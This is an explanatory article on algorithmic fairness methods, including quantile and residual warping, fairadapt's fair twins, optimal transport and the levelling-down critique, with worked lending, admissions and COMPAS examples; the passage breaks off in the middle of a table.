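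For example, suppose 30% of candidates are women and 70% are men. The unconstrained model predicts a salary of 40,000 for one woman and 50,000 for the man with the same rank among men. The fair prediction for both is 0.3 × 40,000 + 0.7 × 50,000 = 47,000. Chzhen and colleagues note that paying such a pair fairly can cost extra. The extra cost is the difference in group shares times the difference in salaries, here 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000. This figure is for one woman and one man, but the company employs more men. If the same salaries applied to 30 women and 70 men, the women would gain 210,000 in total and the men would lose the same amount, so the wage bill would not change.

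The weighted barycenter always keeps the overall average, which matters to a lender that has to forecast its losses. In the earlier example of 2,000 loans, using men as the reference group led to a forecast of 400 defaults instead of 500. Moving both groups to the average default rate would give the correct total of 500.

Chzhen and colleagues adjust a model's predictions, while Feldman and colleagues adjust the features and leave the labels as recorded. Adjusting features is harder because repairing each column separately, as Feldman and colleagues do, can leave group differences in how the columns relate to each other. Suppose that large savings go with large loans among men but not among women. After the repair, each column has the same distribution in both groups, but a model could still predict gender from savings and loan size together. One way to deal with such dependence is to follow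 the causal graph when warping.

### Moving only part of the way

Feldman and colleagues expected a full repair to make the data less useful for prediction, so they added a setting λ between 0 and 1. In what they call the geometric version, the repaired value is

(1 − λ) × recorded value + λ × fully repaired value

The repair ranges from none at λ = 0 to complete at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the second-ranked woman in the lending example moves from 0.55 to 0.5875 and the second-ranked man from 0.70 to 0.6625, which halves their gap. People keep their order within each group. Feldman and colleagues also describe a combinatorial version that moves people part of the way through the list of values already in the data, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group.

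λ works as a dial, but the number itself is hard to interpret. A setting of 0.5 halves the gap, which may still leave a large difference if the original gap was large. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, instead let the developer state how much difference between the groups' predictions is tolerable. For two groups and squared error, they derive the best adjustment exactly. It keeps the weighted average of the two quantile functions and changes only the gap between them.

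How the gap changes depends on how the developer measures it. In the lending example, the gaps at the four positions are 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20. The table shows the gaps that remain with a tolerance of 0.10.

| The tolerance limits | Rule | Remaining gaps, lowest to highest position |
|---|---|---|
| the average gap | subtract the same amount everywhere | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 |
| the root-mean-square gap | multiply by the same factor everywhere | 0.06, 0.10, 0.10, 0.13 |
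| the largest gap | cap every gap at the tolerance | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |

A limit on the average gap leaves the largest difference among the groups' top-ranked members. This might be acceptable to a lender whose threshold is well below that point, but not to a university that admits only the best applicants. Geometric repair toward the weighted average multiplies all gaps by 1 − λ, so it follows the root-mean-square rule. Wang and colleagues' results thus show that this older method is optimal for one measure of the gap, the root mean square, with λ at about 0.35 in this example.

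All these adjustments require knowing which group each person belongs to. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) presents full and partial repairs that don't require this information for individuals, but they work only for a single protected attribute with two values.

### Fair decisions without equal distributions

Some fairness goals don't require both groups to have the same distribution. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, look for the nearest "ideal" distribution. A distribution is ideal if the best possible classifier on it, found without fairness constraints, satisfies the chosen fairness measure exactly, however the two kinds of error are weighted.

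For a single normally distributed feature, this reduces to three conditions. The groups must have the same base rate, the same distance between the averages of good and bad risks (measured in standard deviations), and the same ratio of the good risks' standard deviation to the bad risks'.

Suppose that half of each group are good risks. Among men, good risks have average savings of 6,000 and bad risks 4,000, both with a standard deviation of 1,000. Among women, the averages are 4,000 and 3,000, both with a standard deviation of 500. Women have smaller savings, but in each group the averages are two standard deviations apart. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best cut-offs are 5,000 for men and 3,500 for women, and they approve 84% of the good risks in each group.

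The result depends on a classifier that uses gender. With a single cut-off of 5,000, the lender would approve only about 2% of the women who are good risks. Warping to a common distribution avoids separate cut-offs, which matters where they are illegal or unpopular.

When the recorded distribution is not ideal, Sharma and colleagues search for the ideal distribution closest to it in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They compare changing only the disadvantaged group, which they call affirmative action, with changing both groups. Changing only one group is easier to compute, but in an example with a large initial gap in positive predictions, changing both stayed much closer to the original distribution and achieved perfect fairness and accuracy on the new one.

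The classifier will still be used on people from the original distribution. Sharma and colleagues prove that its error rate on them differs from its error rate on the ideal distribution by at most √(2D), where D is the divergence, and that the gap in true positive rates is at most √(8D). These limits are loose, since even a divergence of 0.005 allows a 10-percentage-point difference in error rate and a 20-point gap in true positive rates.

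The theory also requires data that follow a known family of distributions, such as the normal distribution, and savings and loan amounts often don't. Sharma and colleagues instead applied it to the language model Llama 2's internal representations of short biographies. When a classifier predicted people's professions from the adjusted representations, the gap in true positive rates between women and men shrank for every profession, and accuracy was similar to that of other adjustment methods.

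### Whose distribution counts as normal

Using men as the reference group treats their savings as the savings everyone should have had, and critics can fairly object that this makes men the norm. Bothmann and colleagues do not claim that men's values are better. The calculation works with either group as the reference, so a lender has to choose between them on other grounds.

The choice can depend on how the gap arose. If employers pay men what their work is worth and underpay women, men's savings are a reasonable estimate of what women would have saved under equal treatment. If men earn more partly because women do unpaid work at home, men's savings include an advantage that would shrink if gender had no effect. A distribution between the men's and women's would then be a better estimate. The recorded savings could look the same in both cases, so the lender needs evidence about wages and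 unpaid work from outside its loan records.

Plečko and Meinshausen offer a way to avoid choosing a baseline group. They adapt the data once to each group and train a separate model to predict the outcome in each adapted version, using both versions of a person's features as inputs. They then average the two predictions for each person. This also shares the burden of randomization between the groups. With a single baseline, fairadapt assigns some new values at random for features with few possible values, but only to people outside the baseline group.

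Averaging the two worlds is a value judgement too, because it gives each group's distribution equal weight even if one group makes up 90% of the population. The Wasserstein barycenter would give that group 90% of the weight. Equal weights fit the view that neither group has a better claim to be the norm. Weighting by group size preserves the overall average and changes the data as little as possible in squared distance.

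### The charge of levelling down

The reference also determines whether equality comes from raising one group or lowering the other. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to mean achieving fairness by making every group worse off or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off.

In one hypothetical example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can first flag more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary checks. If a gap remains when further improvement becomes too costly, they can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but this leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and makes no Black patient better off.

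Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that demographic parity doesn't set an approval rate. A model can satisfy parity by approving everybody, nobody or any other share of people, as long as the share is the same in each group. Developers usually set the rate by choosing the most accurate model that meets this condition. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, so the process turns some borderline rejections in the disadvantaged group into approvals and some borderline approvals in the advantaged group into rejections.

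The halfway distribution does the same in the lending example. The lender approves the woman with a 0.65 chance of repaying instead of the man with a 0.70 chance. It makes as many loans as it would without warping and expects almost as many repayments. With a male reference, no man loses a loan, but the lender also has to approve a woman with a 0.55 chance. With a female reference, two men lose their loans and no woman gains one, which is levelling down.

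Whether the halfway distribution deserves the same criticism depends on how scarce loans are. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group. If the lender has money for only four loans, the woman can get one only if somebody else does not, so the man's loss makes her gain possible. If the lender could afford a fifth loan, rejecting him would only make the numbers match.

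Warping women to men comes closest to levelling up, but it can still lower some men's scores because the model is trained on different data, even though the men's own records stay the same. In the German Credit results of Bothmann and colleagues, one 57-year-old man's score fell from 0.91 to 0.87, although men's scores did not change significantly on average.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate that every group must reach, such as a minimum share of cancers detected. A lender could set a similar minimum for the share of good risks it approves in each group. Warping alone does not enforce this minimum, so after choosing the reference, the lender would have to check that every group meets it.

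That check requires the results for each group, since the gap alone doesn't show whether one group's results improved or the other's worsened. In tests with two common fairness toolkits, Mittelstadt and colleagues found that the methods raised the disadvantaged group's rates and lowered the advantaged group's, and that standard reports of the gap didn't show the decline. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) documents a similar problem in a deployed system. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads. The change reduced the disparities that the settlement measured, but it also made the ads more expensive, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

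## Warping features and target with group models and residuals

Once the lender has chosen men as the reference group, it must work out a new loan amount, savings entry and risk label for each woman. Bothmann and colleagues first define these values as if the lender knew every distribution exactly. They then estimate the values from a limited number of records, using a separate prediction model for each group.

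### The rule for a woman's new values

Bothmann and colleagues call their definition rank-preserving interventional distributions. An intervention here is an imagined change to the process that produces the data, and an interventional distribution is the distribution the data would have after that change. The intervention preserves ranks because each woman has the same rank in the men's distribution as she had among comparable women.

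In the credit example, let G be gender (f or m), C age, A the loan amount, S savings and Y risk. A woman of age c who applies for the amount a has the rank

p = P(A ≤ a | C = c, G = f)

and her new amount ã satisfies

P(A ≤ ã | C = c, G = m) = p

In other words, ã has the same rank among men her age as a has among women her age. The rule for savings is the same, with S in place of A.

The rule preserves the order of values but not the distances between them. In the German Credit results, warping raised one 22-year-old woman's requested amount from 1,567 to 2,095 and another's from 1,808 to 2,227, so the difference shrank from 241 to 132.

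The target needs a narrower comparison, since risk depends on amount and savings as well as age. A woman with the recorded label y has the rank

p′ = P(Y ≤ y | A = a, S = s, C = c, G = f)

and her new label ỹ satisfies

P(Y ≤ ỹ | A = ã, S = s̃, C = c, G = m) = p′

The first formula compares her with women who have her recorded amount and savings, and the second compares her with men who have her warped amount and savings. For example, suppose that 70% of men with small savings repay and 80% of other men do, and that warping has changed a woman's savings from small to not small. If the lender still compared her with men who have small savings, it would remove only the direct effect of gender on risk, and her new label would still reflect her savings before warping.

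### Warping in causal order

The formula for the target uses ã and s̃, so the lender has to warp the amount and savings first. More generally, it warps each variable only after the variables whose arrows lead into it. Bothmann and colleagues derive this order by splitting the joint distribution of the data along the causal graph:

P(Y, S, A, C, G) = P(Y | S, A, C, G) × P(S | C, G) × P(A | C, G) × P(C) × P(G)

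The intervention does not change P(C) or P(G), so the fair world has the same ages and the same numbers of women and men as the recorded data. It gives women the men's distribution in the other three factors.

Loan amount and savings can be warped in either order because no arrow connects them. If the lender believed savings affect how much people borrow, it would have to add an arrow from savings to loan amount and warp savings first. It would then rank a woman's loan amount among women with her recorded age and savings, and look up the amount at the same rank among men with her age and her warped savings.

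A variable can also need warping even if no arrow leads to it directly from gender. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) states that the mapping has to cover all descendants of the protected attribute, meaning every variable reachable from it by following arrows. Suppose the lender also records monthly instalments, which depend only on the loan amount. If it warped the amount but not the instalments, a woman could have a loan of 2,400 with the instalments of a loan of 2,000.

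*What Is Fairness?* applies the same procedure to the COMPAS data, with white defendants as the reference group. It warps the number of prior offences, then the degree of the charge, and then the label for whether the person reoffended. For one 63-year-old man, warping lowers the number of prior offences from 23 to 15.

### What keeping a rank presupposes

The rule gives a person's true value in the fair world only under a further condition, strict monotonicity. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this condition for a related method, which also matches quantiles to find the values a person would have had in another group. For loan amounts, the condition means that a single number sums up all the chance influences on a person's amount, and that a higher number always means a higher amount, for women and men alike. A woman at the 0.40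 quantile among women then has the 0.40 quantile of this number, which would also put her at the 0.40 quantile among men.

The condition can fail when several influences matter to different degrees in the two groups. Suppose people borrow more when their car is expensive and less when their family helps them, and family help makes a larger difference among women. A woman with a modest car and no family help may rank near the top among women. If family help mattered less, she might rank only in the middle, but the lender would still give her an amount near the top of the men's distribution.

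### Why the method works with residuals

To apply the definition directly, the lender would need the full distribution of loan amounts among women and men of every age. The German Credit data contain about 310 women of some fifty different ages, or roughly six per age. For the target, a woman's comparison group would also have to share her loan amount and savings, so she would often be its only member.

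Bothmann and colleagues therefore model only the centre of each distribution, such as the average loan amount at a given age, and compute the ranks from the residuals. A residual is the recorded value minus the predicted one, so a woman with a residual of −300 asked for 300 less than the model predicted for her age. If a shortfall of 300 is equally unusual at every age, the lender can rank her among all women instead of only those her age.

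Social scientists have used residuals in a similar way to explain why two groups have different distributions of an outcome such as wages. In *Decomposition methods*, Giesecke and Jann list a 1993 approach by Juhn, Murphy and Pierce that uses regression residuals to fill in values for another group, alongside approaches that model the quantiles themselves. Fairadapt models the quantiles, using quantile regression forests.

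### The five steps for a loan amount

Suppose the data contain five women and five men. One of the women is 30 and asks to borrow 2,000. The lender computes her warped amount as follows.

1. It trains one model on the women's records and another on the men's, each predicting the loan amount from age. For a 30-year-old, the female model predicts 2,300 and the male model 2,900.
2. It computes everyone's residual from the model for their own group. Hers is 2,000 − 2,300 = −300. The women's residuals are −600, −300, 0, 200 and 700, and the men's are −900, −500, 100, 400 and 900.
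3. It finds her rank among the women's residuals. Two of the five are −300 or lower, so her rank is 2/5 = 0.4.
4. It finds the male residual at that rank, which is the smallest one that at least 40% of the men's residuals do not exceed. This is −500.
5. It adds this residual to the male model's prediction for her age. Her warped amount is 2,900 − 500 = 2,400.

If all five women were 30, the method would change their amounts like this:

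| Recorded amount | Female residual | Rank | Male residual | Warped amount | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | −600 | 0.2 | −900 | 2,000 | +300 |
| 2,000 | −300 | 0.4 | −500 | 2,400 | +400 |
| 2,300 | 0 | 0.6 | 100 | 3,000 | +700 |
| 2,500 | 200 | 0.8 | 400 | 3,300 | +800 |
| 3,000 | 700 | 1.0 | 900 | 3,800 | +800 |

Steps 3 and 4 give the women's amounts the same spread as the men's. Adding 600, the difference between the two predictions, to every woman's amount would also have closed the gap in averages, but the women's amounts would still have been less spread out, and a model could have used the narrower spread to guess someone's gender.

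Programmers are better off using the formulas in the revised version of the paper by Bothmann and colleagues, because the first version defines the residual as the prediction minus the recorded value, which does not fit step 5. Under that definition, the woman's residual would be +300 and her rank 0.8. The male residual at that rank would be +500, so she would end up with 3,400 instead of 2,400.

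The groups are rarely the same size. With 310 women and 690 men, each woman can receive a different male residual. If the men were warped toward the women instead, 690 men would have to share 310 female residuals. This gives some support to the advice to warp the smaller group toward the larger.

The lender can use any prediction model. Bothmann and colleagues use gamma regression, which suits positive amounts, and logistic regression for savings and risk. For the COMPAS data, *What Is Fairness?* uses Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to predict the number of prior offences.

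A very flexible model can cause problems, however, because the method computes residuals on the same data it used to train the models. If the male model has nearly memorised the men's loan amounts, their residuals will all be close to zero. Every 30-year-old woman would then receive almost exactly the male model's prediction for her age, which would erase the differences between these women. A lender using such a model could compute the residuals on records held back from training.

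### Warping a yes-or-no target

Repayment labels, like savings, have only two values, so many people are tied. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that many ranks then lead to the same value. If 40% of women default, a woman who defaulted could have any rank up to 0.4. If only 20% of comparable men default, ranks up to 0.2 correspond to a default among men, and ranks from 0.2 to 0.4 correspond to a repayment. The lender needs a rule to decide which of the women who defaulted belong in the higher range.

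Bothmann and colleagues again use residuals, now from models that predict the probability of repayment, with repayment coded as 1 and default as 0. Suppose five women had predicted probabilities of 0.60, 0.50, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55, and only the first two defaulted. The five men's residuals are −0.80, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, so one man defaulted and four repaid. The men's model, using the women's warped amounts and savings, predicts 0.80 for every woman.

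| Woman | Recorded label | Female prediction | Residual | Rank | Male residual | Warped score | Warped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | default | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.2 | −0.80 | 0.00 | default |
| Second | default | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.95 | repaid |
| Third | repaid | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 | repaid |
| Fourth | repaid | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | repaid |
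| Fifth | repaid | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.05 | repaid |

The warped score is the male prediction plus the male residual. It can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, so it is not a probability. To turn it back into a label, the lender counts scores of 0.5 or higher as repaid. The second woman's label changes to repaid, which raises the women's repayment rate from 3/5 to 4/5, the same as the men's.

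Savings, the other variable with two values, gets a score in the same way. When the lender then warps the target, it feeds this score into the male risk model without rounding it to 0 or 1. This preserves the difference between two women with scores of 0.1 and 0.4, who would both count as not having small savings after rounding. The drawback is that the male risk model was fitted only to men with values of 0 or 1, although a logistic regression can still process a score of 0.4 or 1.05.

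Leininger and colleagues obtained a similar result with real data when they warped Black applicants' mortgage records toward those of white applicants. Warping raised the approval rate in the Black applicants' labels from 48.6% to 67.9%, the same as for white applicants. The share with a high debt ratio fell from 70.2% to 62.9%, which also matched the white applicants' share. The share borrowing to buy a home rose from 34.7% to 38.4%, slightly below the white applicants' 39.0%.

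The match may not be exact, because the method adds one man's residual to a prediction for someone else. The residual of 0.15 in the example comes from a man whose predicted probability was 0.85. If the male model had predicted only 0.30 for the second woman, her score would have been 0.45, so her label would have stayed a default and the women's repayment rate would have stayed at 3/5.

### Whether the right label flips

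The method flips the second woman's label from default to repayment and leaves the first woman's as it is, even though the second had a lower predicted chance of repaying (50%, compared with 60%). This happens because the method ranks people by their residuals, which measure how far they fell short of the prediction. Both women defaulted, but the first fell further short, so she has the lower rank.

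Warping is meant to undo defaults that gender caused, and a default by the woman with the lower prediction may be more likely to be one of them. This could justify giving her the better label, which otherwise looks perverse because she seemed the worse risk.

To compare the two cases, suppose that each person has a hidden number, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and defaults if it falls below their probability of default. The first woman's probability of default was 0.40, so her number must be below 0.40. In the fair world she would default only if it were below 0.20, since the male model gives her an 80% chance of repaying. Half of the range from 0 to 0.40 lies above 0.20, so there is a 50% chance that she would have repaid. The second woman's number must be below 0.50, and three fifths of that range lies above 0.20, so her chance is 60%. In general, if the female model predicts a repayment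 probability of p_f and the male model a higher one, p_m, the chance that a defaulter would have repaid is

1 − (1 − p_m)/(1 − p_f)

If only one of the two labels can flip, the second woman's is therefore the better choice. But the evidence for choosing her is weak, because the two women's chances of repaying are close, at 60% and 50%. The method still treats one woman as certain to repay and the other as certain to default.

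The defence also depends on the male model predicting the same probability for both women. Suppose instead that the second woman's prediction was low mainly because of her age, which gender does not affect. The male model might then give her 0.55, while still giving the first woman 0.80. By the formula, the second woman now has only a 10% chance of having defaulted because of her gender, while the first woman still has a 50% chance. The method would still flip the same label as before, since the second woman's score would be 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70 and the first woman's 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. This choice is hard to defend because the ranks come from the female model alone, whereas the effect of gender shows in the difference between the two models' predictions.

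One alternative is to stop carrying a person's luck over into the fair world. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) does this for features. To construct a person's counterpart in another group, its method keeps an underlying characteristic inferred from their data and redraws the rest at random, treating it as outside disturbance, such as a distracting neighbour who stops a pupil from finishing homework. If the lender did the same with the five labels, every woman would have an 80% chance of a repaid label, whatever she did in reality. The repayment rate would again average 80%, and the lender would not have to pick a defaulter to favour. However, each woman who repaid would have a 20% chance of being recorded as a defaulter.

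Whether any single label is flipped matters less for training than which kinds of applicants tend to have their labels flipped. If the flipped labels belong mostly to defaulters with low predictions, the model will underestimate how much the features behind those predictions matter.

Something like this may have happened in the COMPAS experiment, which aimed to lower the reoffending rate in the labels of defendants who were not white. Among people who reoffended, those with the highest predicted risk, often people with many prior offences, have the smallest residuals, so the method flips their labels first. The weight of each prior offence in the final prediction model fell from 0.15 on the recorded data to 0.05 on the warped data, though other changes to the data could also have contributed to the drop.

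### What the shortcut assumes about errors

*What Is Fairness?* states the assumption behind the residuals explicitly. Each recorded value is the model's prediction plus an error, and the errors are equally spread out at all background values. For loan amounts, this means

A = prediction for the person's group and age + error

where the error has the same distribution at 25 as at 50. The women's errors may have a different distribution from the men's, since each group has its own model.

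Suppose the assumption fails because older women's loan amounts vary much more than younger women's, while men's vary equally at both ages:

| | Residuals at age 25 | Residuals at age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −100, −50, 0, 50, 100 | −1,000, −500, 0, 500, 1,000 |
| Men | −400, −200, 0, 200, 400 | −400, −200, 0, 200, 400 |

The 25-year-old woman with a residual of 100 asked for more than any other woman her age, so she should receive the highest male residual, 400. But the method ranks her among all ten women, and two older women are above her, so her rank is 0.8 and she receives only 200. The 50-year-old woman with a residual of 500 is fourth from the lowest among the five women her age and should receive 200. Among all ten women she is ninth from the lowest, so she receives 400. The lender would make the younger woman's amount 200 too low and the older woman's 200 too high.

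Unequal spread does less harm when it follows the same pattern in both groups. If the men's residuals were exactly twice the women's at each age, the younger woman would correctly receive 200 and the older woman 1,000. This works because the two groups in the example also have the same mix of ages. The lender most needs to look for a spread that changes with age differently for women and men, which it can check by plotting each group's residuals against age.

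Loan amounts often violate the assumption, since large loans tend to vary more than small ones. Gamma regression normally allows for this. In Bothmann and colleagues' simulation, which used gamma distributions, the warped amounts still came close to those in the fair world.

Adding errors can also produce impossible values. If the male model predicts a loan of 800 for a woman with the lowest rank in the five-woman example, her warped amount is 800 − 900 = −100. Taking logarithms first avoids this, and Leininger and colleagues use the logarithm of the loan amount in their mortgage data. An error then multiplies the predicted amount instead of adding to it, so the result is always positive. The assumption is then that amounts vary by the same percentage at every age, which is often more realistic for money.

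No such transformation helps with yes-or-no variables. If a woman has a 50% chance of repaying, her residual is −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. If she has an 80% chance, it is −0.8 one time in five and 0.2 otherwise. The distribution of the residuals therefore changes with the prediction, so the assumption can hold only if everyone in the group has the same predicted probability.

Ranking each woman only among women with the same prediction would not help either. Suppose a group of women all have a 50% chance of repaying, and the male model predicts 80% for all of them. The women who defaulted all have the same residual and therefore the same rank, 0.5. Among men with an 80% chance, that rank belongs to someone who repaid. Every default in the group would become a repayment, raising the women's repayment rate to 100%, above the men's 80%. To reach 80%, the lender would have to flip only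 some of these labels, although nothing in its records distinguishes the women who defaulted from one another.

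## Warping with fair twins and optimal transport

Plečko and Meinshausen's method, fairadapt, chooses at random which of the women who defaulted get changed labels when nothing in the records distinguishes them from one another. It also estimates whole distributions, whereas the residual-based method estimates only their centres, and it lets the developer keep resolving variables as recorded.

### Computing a fair twin

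Fairadapt sets the protected attribute to a baseline value for everyone and recomputes every variable that the attribute affects, directly or indirectly. The recomputed version of a person is their fair twin. For each of these variables, the method finds the person's rank among members of their own group who have the same values for the variable's direct causes. The twin receives the value at that rank among members of the baseline group who have the twin's values for those causes.

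Plečko and Meinshausen illustrate this with university admissions. Gender affects an applicant's school grades, admission test result and final score, which decides admission. Grades also affect the test result, and both affect the final score. Women are the baseline, so only the men's values change. Suppose a man has 80 points for grades, 65 on the test and a final score of 72.

1. His grades have rank 0.70 among men. The 0.70 quantile among women is 74, so his twin has 74.
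2. Among men with grades of 80, his test result has rank 0.60. Among women with grades of 74, the 0.60 quantile is 58, so his twin has 58.
3. Among men with grades of 80 and a test result of 65, his final score has rank 0.50. Among women with grades of 74 and a test result of 58, the 0.50 quantile is 63, so his twin has 63.

Now suppose the university treats the test as a resolving variable. The twin keeps the test result of 65, and step 3 uses women with grades of 74 and a test result of 65. If their 0.50 quantile is 67, the man loses five points instead of nine. With E for grades, T for the test, Y for the final score and a tilde for the twin's values, step 3 is

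P(Y ≤ ỹ | E = ẽ, T = t̃, female) = P(Y ≤ y | E = e, T = t, male)

Keeping the test as recorded means replacing t̃ with t.

Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2024) ran both versions on 500 artificial applicants in *fairadapt*. Women's final scores were on average 0.70 lower than men's. The gap fell to 0.07 when the software warped the test result and to 0.30 when it left the test result unchanged. In a third run, they specified only the order of the variables, which here amounts to the same graph, and the gap was below 0.01, so the remaining 0.07 in the first run probably reflects estimation error.

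If the university warps grades but keeps the test result, it also keeps the part of the test result that came from better grades. Plečko and Meinshausen sketch a finer version that selects individual arrows. Suppose black people have more convictions partly because police watch them more closely, and a parole board wants to remove only that part. The twin then receives the number of convictions that a black person with the same rank would have if police watched them only as closely as they watch white people.

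Fair twins can also change people's order. Plečko and Meinshausen list five non-white men aged 30 from the COMPAS data, with white people as the baseline. One man's prior offences fall from 17 to 13 and another's from 20 to 11, which reverses their order. The second man also had two juvenile felonies, while his twin has none. Twenty prior offences are probably less unusual among men with such a juvenile record, so he would rank lower among them. The method preserves order only between people in the same group who have equal values for all the earlier variables.

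### Estimating ranks with a forest

To find the ranks, fairadapt normally uses quantile regression forests, which Meinshausen introduced in 2006. A decision tree sorts people into small sets by yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether their grades exceed 75. A random forest is a collection of many such trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. An ordinary forest predicts an average, while a quantile regression forest keeps the recorded values of everyone who shares a set with the person in question and gives more weight to those who do so in more trees.

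For the man with grades of 80, suppose the forest for men gives weight to five men:

| Test result | 50 | 58 | 65 | 70 | 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The weights up to his own result of 65 add up to 0.6, which is his rank. The software then finds the value at which the cumulative weight in the women's forest reaches 0.6.

This can correct the main weakness of residuals. If loan amounts vary more among older women, the forest can compare a 50-year-old mainly with women near her age. But Plečko and Meinshausen, who say they chose forests for their speed, warn that forests may perform worse when the spread varies. This is probably because the questions in a tree are usually chosen to separate averages, so two ages with the same average loan but different spreads can end up in the same set.

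The software also offers linear quantile regression and neural networks. In a simulation with curved relationships between the variables, the linear method removed only part of the group difference. Plečko and Meinshausen generally recommend forests, but think neural networks may work best on smaller samples.

A developer can compare these options by their quantile loss, which the software can compute on records it held back from fitting. For the 0.75 quantile, a recorded value 4 above the prediction gives a loss of 0.75 × 4 = 3, and one 4 below gives a loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1. The average loss is lowest when three quarters of the values lie below the prediction.

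### When a value does not fix a rank

A recorded default is compatible with a range of ranks, and fairadapt effectively draws one at random. In the earlier example with five women, the two who defaulted had default probabilities of 40% and 50%, compared with 20% for comparable men. The two women's labels would therefore change with probabilities of 50% and 60%, respectively.

Random draws avoid the other method's dependence on residuals and give the right rate at every level of risk. If 40% of a group of women default, the draws keep half of the default labels, which leaves a default rate of 20%. If 50% default, the draws keep two fifths, which also leaves 20%.

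The same idea works for variables with more than two values. Suppose 50% of women have no savings, 30% have some and 20% have large savings, while the shares among men are 30%, 40% and 30%. If we match women to men from the bottom up, 60% of the women with no savings stay in that group and 40% move to "some". A third of the women with some savings move to "large". This gives women the same shares as men while moving people as little as possible.

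The software can order categories that have no natural order, such as occupations, by how often people from the baseline group in each category have a positive outcome. If no order makes sense, it treats every change of category as equally large.

The drawback is that two women with identical records can receive different values, and a second run can reverse them. Plečko and Meinshausen show why averaging over many runs does not solve this. In their example, a yes-or-no feature determines the outcome, and 50% of the baseline group and 40% of the other group have a "yes". To match the rates, one sixth of the other group's "no" entries must change. If everyone with a "no" instead receives the average value of one sixth, a classifier cannot tell them apart and must approve all of them or none, so the group's approval rate is either 100% or 40%.

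### An assumption that no data can test

A fair twin is correct only if, after a change of gender, the person would keep their rank on every variable the method warps. Plečko and Meinshausen call this the quantile preservation assumption. Each rank is relative to people with the same values for that variable's causes.

Suppose three men have test results of 60, 70 and 80, and three women have 50, 55 and 70. The method assumes that the man with 80 would have scored 70 as a woman, and the man with 60 would have scored 50. But the man with 80 might instead have scored 50, and the man with 60 might have scored 70. The six test results are the same in both cases. Even an experiment that could assign people a gender at random would not distinguish the two cases, because it would still observe each person with only one gender.

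Plečko and Meinshausen defend the assumption on other grounds. Matching ranks changes the values as little as possible, and reordering people within their own group would be hard to justify. They also argue that genetic, parenting and societal factors would have stayed the same if a woman had been born male. The last point is weak for parenting, since many parents treat daughters and sons differently. The first two points are reasons for a decision-maker to preserve ranks, and they would hold even if people's ranks would have changed.

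If the assumption is false, the fair twins are wrong, but the method still makes the groups' distributions equal. In the example, the three men's twins have results of 50, 55 and 70 whichever possibility is true, and these are the women's results. This holds in general because ranks within a group are always spread evenly between 0 and 1, and looking up evenly spread ranks in the baseline distribution reproduces that distribution. The same argument applies to each later variable in the graph. A classifier that uses only the warped features will therefore give both groups the same distribution of predictions. If there are resolving variables, the guarantee covers only the differences that do not come from them.

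How much the assumption matters therefore depends on the use. A lender needs it to tell a rejected applicant what her savings would have been as a man, but not if it only wants equal average scores.

The guarantee still requires a correct graph, accurate estimates and no unmeasured factor that affects two of the variables. Plečko and Meinshausen consider the last condition their method's biggest limitation. The later software by Plečko and colleagues relaxes it by letting the developer declare that two variables share a hidden cause, such as nerves that affect both the test and the final score. It then ranks people using a larger set of earlier variables. This doesn't help if the hidden cause affects both the protected attribute and something the attribute directly affects. The data then no longer determine the answer, and the software may return an error.

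### Whether the two methods give different numbers

Bothmann and colleagues write that fairadapt uses quantiles in a similar way to their own method, but in a different counterfactual world. In the credit example, with men as the baseline, fairadapt's rules for the loan amount, savings and the target are the same as those given earlier for rank-preserving interventions. So the two definitions give the same numbers if all the variables are continuous, nothing in the graph affects gender and the developer chooses no resolving variables. The only difference in the data is then that fairadapt also changes the gender column, which has no effect on a model that ignores gender.

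What differs is the interpretation, since only fairadapt describes the warped values as those the woman would have had as a man.

In practice the numbers also differ, for two reasons. First, fairadapt draws values for yes-or-no variables at random, while the other method carries a score forward. Second, forests and residuals will give somewhat different ranks on the same data.

Comparing the groups directly would no longer be enough if the protected attribute had causes of its own. Suppose the attribute is religion, and region affects both religion and savings. Part of the difference in savings between religious groups then comes from where people live. Under either definition, the lender would have to compare people from the same region. The first version of fairadapt did not allow for such causes, but the 2024 version does.

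### Matching several features at once

Both methods need a causal graph, but optimal transport can match groups on several features together without one. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) describes it as turning one pile of sand into another with as little effort as possible. Each grain is a bit of probability, and effort is usually measured as the squared distance it travels. For a single feature, the solution is to match ranks. Several features have no single ranking, but the solution still tends to keep people's relative position. De Lara and colleagues applied the method to the heights and weights of 247 men and 260 women. The counterpart of a man of 190 cm and 80 kg was a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg.

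Matching each feature separately would be simpler, but it has the same weakness as the column-by-column repair of Feldman and colleagues. Suppose there are two men, one with savings of 3 and a loan of 3 (in thousands), the other with savings of 4 and a loan of 4. The first column below shows the recorded values for two women, with savings first.

| | Recorded | Each feature separately | Optimal transport | Savings first, then loan |
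|---|---|---|---|---|
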